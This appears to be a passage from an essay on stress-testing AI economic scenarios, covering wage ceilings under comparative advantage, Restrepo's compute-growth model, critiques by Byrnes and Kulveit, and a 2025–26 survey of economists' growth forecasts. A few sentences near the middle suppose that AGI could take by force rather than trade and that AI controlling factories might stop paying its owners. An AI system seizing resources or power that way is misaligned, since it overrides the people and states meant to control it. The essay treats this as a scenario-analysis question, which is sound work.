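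This answers much of the objection, because consistent combinations become states where a scenario could settle, and inconsistent ones become states it might pass through. A twenty-year scenario that stays inconsistent throughout needs an explanation, but in a two-year scenario the inconsistency may be what it is meant to describe.

The extended method still cannot show how long a strained state would last, because the analyst chooses whether a step represents six months or six years. Ross describes the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against treating its paths as if they had been tested against economic data.

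Random scores also cannot reveal a descriptor that nobody listed. If the experts leave out private credit, no number of runs will produce a crisis that starts with a loan to a software company. Someone who did not choose the descriptors is more likely to notice that one is missing.

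## Outside critique, and critique of the economists

Armies and software companies employ red teams, people whose job is to attack a plan before an enemy or an accident does. A red team can do the same for a scenario, since people who did not write it have no stake in the ending and did not choose what to leave out. The work has four steps:

1. Write down every causal link, so that "AI arrives and the city goes bankrupt" becomes a chain of separate claims.
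2. For each link, list the people it affects and ask what they would do next. Albrecht shortens this question to "And then what?"
3. Reverse the assumptions one at a time to find the one that the conclusion cannot do without.
4. Try to repair the scenario by adding the most plausible fact that would make the conclusion follow after all.

Suppose an author writes that AI halves the hours lawyers spend on a lawsuit, so law firms dismiss half their lawyers and the office districts where they worked empty out. But clients then pay lower fees, so some people who would have dropped a dispute sue instead, and the people they sue need lawyers too. Some of the dismissed lawyers open their own practices and charge less, and landlords cut rents until other tenants take the empty floors.

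Most of these responses only soften the outcome, but one could cancel it. If lawsuits become cheaper and their number doubles, lawyers work as many hours as before and firms have no reason to dismiss them. The whole chain therefore depends on the number of lawsuits less than doubling, an assumption the author never mentioned.

The author could repair the scenario by pointing to the courts. The number of judges is roughly fixed, so cheaper lawyers would lengthen the queue for a hearing, and a client facing a six-year wait may not bother to sue. Readers can test this version by checking whether court delays grow before the layoffs come. This version fails if governments let AI decide small claims.

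Critics often reject a scenario without first trying to repair it. A critic who stopped at the phrase "Ghost GDP" would have rejected the Citrini memo's recession too, even though the recession did not depend on that phrase.

### Do assigned critics help?

Laboratory experiments provide some support for assigning a critic. The management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled such studies in 1990 and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate attacked an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. In 1980 the psychologists Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people judged their own accuracy better after writing down reasons their answer might be wrong.

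Critics seem to help more when they believe their own criticism. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, a person who really held a minority view prompted more original thinking than someone who merely acted as devil's advocate. A scenario's author would therefore do better to find a reader who thinks the scenario is wrong than to ask a colleague to play devil's advocate. But these experiments used short tasks, and none tested stories about an economy years ahead.

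Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied a mild form of outside checking to the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They contacted participants whose answers were inconsistent, for example because their scenario probabilities did not sum to one, and let them revise. The group's overall forecasts barely changed. This is weak evidence against red teams, because such a check catches arithmetic errors but doesn't involve asking participants what would happen next in a scenario.

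### What comparative advantage guarantees

Albrecht's reply to Citrini includes an argument that economists often make about AI, so it is a good case for asking economists the same questions. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care. In one hour, it can do coding that would take a person 100 hours, or care that would take a person 10. To provide care that would take a person one hour, AI gives up coding that would take a person 10 hours, while a person gives up only one hour of coding. People are worse than AI at care, but they give up less coding to provide it, so they have a comparative advantage in care.

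And then what? An employer who needs ten hours of care can hire a person for ten hours or an AI for one, so

human wage ≤ hourly cost of AI ÷ 10

Wages also can't fall below a hundredth of the AI's hourly cost, because a person offered less could code instead, and 100 hours of human coding replace one hour of AI coding.

| Cost of one AI-hour | Highest possible wage in care | What the same person could earn by coding |
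|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| $72.50 | $7.25 | $0.73 |
| $20 | $2 | $0.20 |

If people cannot supply all the care that buyers want, AI supplies the rest and the wage equals the ceiling. The middle row shows the US federal minimum wage. Once an AI-hour costs less than $72.50, no employer in this example can legally hire a carer without losing money.

A wage of $2 is less terrible than it sounds if prices have fallen too. Before AI, an hour's wage for care work bought an hour of coding. At the ceiling, it still buys an hour of care, and it buys ten hours of coding because AI does the coding for a hundredth of the former hourly cost. In an economy with only coding and care, no care worker would be poorer.

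The danger comes from things that AI does not make cheaper, above all land. A carer who works 160 hours a month for $2 an hour earns $320, which does not cover $800 in rent. If AI companies want the same land for data centres and solar panels, the rent may go up.

Comparative advantage implies that there is some work where people are at the smallest disadvantage relative to AI, and that hiring them for it at a low enough wage saves scarce AI time. But that wage may be below the legal minimum or too low to live on. Albrecht concedes that wages may fall, and calls lower wages the adjustment that keeps people competitive. This answers the claim that people will be useless, but CitriniResearch also wrote that new jobs paid a fraction of what the old ones did, which is compatible with comparative advantage.

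The reason AI time is scarce also matters. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that a person who provides care cannot code in the same hour, but the owner of an AI can start another copy. AI care then costs only as much as running that copy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any work a person can. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2025) guesses from the amount of calculation in a human brain that running an AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour. At $0.10, the ceiling on the care wage would be one cent an hour.

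The guess may be far too low, but hiring costs can eliminate the job long before the wage falls to a cent. If supervising and insuring a carer costs $3 an hour, an employer facing a ceiling of $2 would not hire one even for free. Kulveit compares adults in such an economy to five-year-olds today, whose work has some value in theory but whom nobody employs.

### When computing power keeps growing

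*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the wage ceiling to a whole economy. Restrepo, an economist, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, nobody earns more in the long run than the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and logistics are possible bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it.

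If the number of carers is fixed and computing power keeps growing, an economy that uses AI only for coding gets more and more code but no more care. Extra care becomes so valuable that it is worth moving some AI into it, which seems to contradict comparative advantage, under which people would keep care and AI would keep coding. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because the pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

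In the simplest case, where AI can take over everything, the result is

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

where A is the output from one unit of computing power. Suppose it would take 100 units to replace all workers and the economy has another 100. Workers then receive half of all income. After computing power has doubled ten times, the economy has 102,400 units and output is about 500 times as large. Workers earn exactly what they earned before, which is now 0.1 percent of income.

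Restrepo finds that average wages still end up higher than before AGI. But output in the model comes only from work, done by people or machines, so people and machines never compete for land. Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power as given, and the value of each unit in production settles at A however much computing power there is. Anyone who cites the model as evidence that workers will be fine should first defend those two assumptions.

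### Assumptions that economists rarely state

Byrnes, who works on AI safety, extends the criticism to economics teaching in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025). One of the four complaints is about the words "labour" and "capital". Capital usually means tools that people own, and these do not start companies or learn a new trade. An AGI could do both, and its owners could also manufacture it like a tool. An economist who classes it as capital may imagine something like a better injection-moulding machine.

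The distinction also affects the accounts. Suppose AI-run companies produce 95 percent of an economy's output and invest all their revenue in more AI-run companies. The accounts balance because this spending counts as investment, but people receive only the other 5 percent. Kulveit asks modellers to state whether AIs own capital and whether their spending counts as consumption. Modellers cannot get the answers from an accounting check, and a scenario can pass one even if its economic growth benefits nobody.

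Byrnes also argues that the market for AGI would have no equilibrium price. Economists believe that extra workers eventually find productive things to do, so the value of AGI labour should stay high. They also believe that manufacturers make more of a profitable product and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price should fall. If both are true, a high price leads to more AGI, the additional AGI is put to new work, and growth exceeds 100 percent a year.

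The economists also leave out force. Economics courses teach that trade is better for both sides than isolation, but a much stronger party may do better by taking than by trading. Byrnes expects AGI to become that party. Kulveit adds that ownership is often just a database entry that has value only while a state is willing and able to enforce it. A scenario in which a few owners collect nearly all income for decades therefore needs an explanation of why voters, soldiers or the AI systems themselves let them keep it.

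General-equilibrium models usually assume that property rights are secure. Economists can use them to test, for example, whether the robot factories in *AI 2027* would pay for themselves, but not whether an AI that controls those factories would keep paying anyone.

Kulveit calculates that if an analysis depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6 percent of cases. This treats the assumptions as independent, but courts, markets and property rights tend to survive or collapse together. If all ten assumptions always held or failed together, the figure would be 60 percent. So the calculation is a poor estimate of how often economists are wrong, but it is still a good reason to list the assumptions.

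### How economists reply

Economists can answer some of these objections within ordinary theory. One reader replied to Byrnes that a market can clear at every moment while supply and demand both keep growing. That seems right, and Davidson and colleagues derive explosive growth from a fairly conventional model. Byrnes's stronger argument is that nobody should assume a stable price for AGI without working out whether supply or demand grows faster.

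The same reader doubted that economists confuse AGI with machinery, and thought they do not expect AI to become that capable. The reader quoted Tyler Cowen, a frequent target of such complaints, who has written that AI is partly an increase in labour supply, partly in capital and partly in productivity. Byrnes accepts that economists may doubt AGI will arrive, but objects when they never consider the possibility.

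Some economists agree with the critics. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits to working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. An economist who commented on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* blames the journals, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risks. Two accounts are too few to show how common this neglect is, and there are clear exceptions, including Restrepo and Anton Korinek. Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* is about what economics predicts for a world with such computers.

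A more basic defence is that every model leaves things out. Kulveit accepts this defence for a narrow model with clearly marked assumptions, but objects to presenting its results as a forecast. By that standard, the Anthropic Institute's scenarios hold up quite well, since Korinek and colleagues are open about what their model leaves out.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

The survey by Karger and colleagues shows what economists predict when asked to assume powerful AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public made predictions about the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

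In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues told participants to count a capability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. They added that regulation or social norms could delay its use.

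| Median forecast under rapid progress | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Range for 2045–2049 (10th to 90th percentile) | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 62% | 60% | 33% |

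The median growth forecast for the late 2040s, among economists and AI experts combined, is 4.0 percent. That is about as fast as America grew from 1951 to 1973, when its population was growing faster. No group's median was close to the 30 percent that some writers on AI consider possible, although a quarter of the AI experts expected at least 10 percent.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. That figure is probably out of date, since AI improved a lot after the survey closed. The growth forecasts should be less outdated because they assume the progress happens.

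#### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* generously describes the 69 participants as "leading economists". Only two came from the group that Karger and colleagues recruited as well known, and 37 percent had published in one of the top five economics journals. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts in all, so those who took part may be unusually interested in AI.

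The survey form also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts towards the past. When participants departed from the scenario's wording, they most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Some of the forecasts may therefore describe an economy that still lacks good robots.

Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree more about the effects of a given level of AI than about how good AI will be. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. For GDP growth up to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 16.1 percent of the total variance in economists' forecasts, and disagreement about the level accounts for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. However, if economists pictured different AI capabilities when they read "rapid",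 some of the 16.1 percent is disagreement about how good AI will be.

The forecasts can also be given the kind of accounting check that a scenario should pass. GDP growth equals growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked. For 2025–2029 under rapid progress, the median economist expects output per hour to rise by 3.2 percent a year. The forecasts for participation and unemployment imply that the employed share of adults falls by about 1.5 percent a year. If hours per worker stay the same, the adult population would have to grow by 1.6 percent a year for GDP to grow at the predicted 3.3 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the declining immigration that some of the economists mention.

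The forecasts for the late 2040s fit together much better. Each economist's forecasts may be consistent even where the medians are not, because the medians for different questions can come from different people. But a scenario that copies a row of medians will contain the same mismatch.

### What could hold growth to 4 percent

Economists explained their forecasts by pointing to slow adoption, an ageing population, political instability, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. These factors could reasonably explain the forecasts for 2030, when the AI in the scenario has only just arrived, but they would have to be much stronger to explain the forecasts for the late 2040s.

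The survey's own figures suggest where the constraint would have to be. In standard growth accounting,

GDP growth = productivity growth + labour share × growth of labour + capital share × growth of capital

where productivity growth is whatever the growth of labour and capital does not explain. For 2045–2049 under rapid progress, the median economist expects GDP growth of 3.5 percent, productivity growth of 2.5 percent and a labour share of 45 percent. If the amount of labour is roughly constant, the capital stock grows by only 1 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8 percent a year.

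It is odd for capital to grow more slowly than output in a world where machines can do most jobs. Capital would also receive a larger share of income than today, so each unit would earn more and more, and investors would normally respond by building faster. AI experts also expect productivity growth of 2.5 percent, but their forecasts imply capital growth of nearly 5 percent a year. Economists and AI experts seem to agree about the technology but disagree about how much of it people will build.

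#### Slow adoption

Economists expect AI to assist with 24.2 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. If AI doubles what a person produces in an assisted hour, the increase in assisted hours adds about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, the total is close to their forecast. Even a tenfold gain per assisted hour would add only 3.7 points a year.

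So slow adoption can reconcile the two if AI mostly assists people. But the calculation leaves out AI that works without anyone present, which would be possible in the rapid scenario. If such AI produced nothing in 2030 but as much as the rest of the economy by 2050, it would add another 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. A scenario with 4 percent growth therefore needs a reason why companies would leave so much of this work undone for 20 years. Several economists noted that electric motors took decades to change factories, but AI may spread faster because, unlike motors, it could do some of the redesign itself.

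#### Energy, chips and ageing

Power stations and chip factories take years to build, but less than 20. Economists themselves expect AI to use 15 percent of American electricity in 2050. At today's level of generation, that is about 73 gigawatts, enough to run almost 120 million of the standard chips in Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, even if chips became no more efficient after 2027. If one chip could do one person's job, those chips could replace most American workers. Energy would remain the constraint only if an AI worker needed far more computing power than one chip provides, or if voters and regulators kept blocking construction.

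An ageing population is a weaker explanation. It slows growth by shrinking the workforce, which matters much less if machines can do the work. Economists who rely on this explanation assume that people remain necessary for some other reason.

#### Work that stays slow

The Baumol effect could also hold growth down for a long time. If AI-produced goods grow by 30 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent, total output grows by 4 percent when AI-produced goods make up only 7 percent of spending.

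But in the rapid scenario, AI and robots can do most of the slow work too. In Restrepo's model, the more valuable a bottleneck becomes, the more owners gain by automating it. The work would stay slow only if the law required a person, customers insisted on one, or the work depended on something in fixed supply, such as land.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI lowers the cost of doing work faster than the cost of checking it, so growth depends on how much people can verify. If an engineer can properly check only ten bridge designs a month, increasing AI's output from a hundred designs to a million doesn't increase the number that get checked.

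This would explain slow growth well if AI were less reliable than people. In the survey's scenario, though, AI is equally reliable, so it could presumably check the designs too, unless courts and insurers still demanded an engineer's signature. If a shortage of checkers is holding the economy back, people who can sign off on AI's work should also earn far more than other professionals. That is hard to reconcile with a labour share that falls to 45 percent, unless very few people are qualified to sign.
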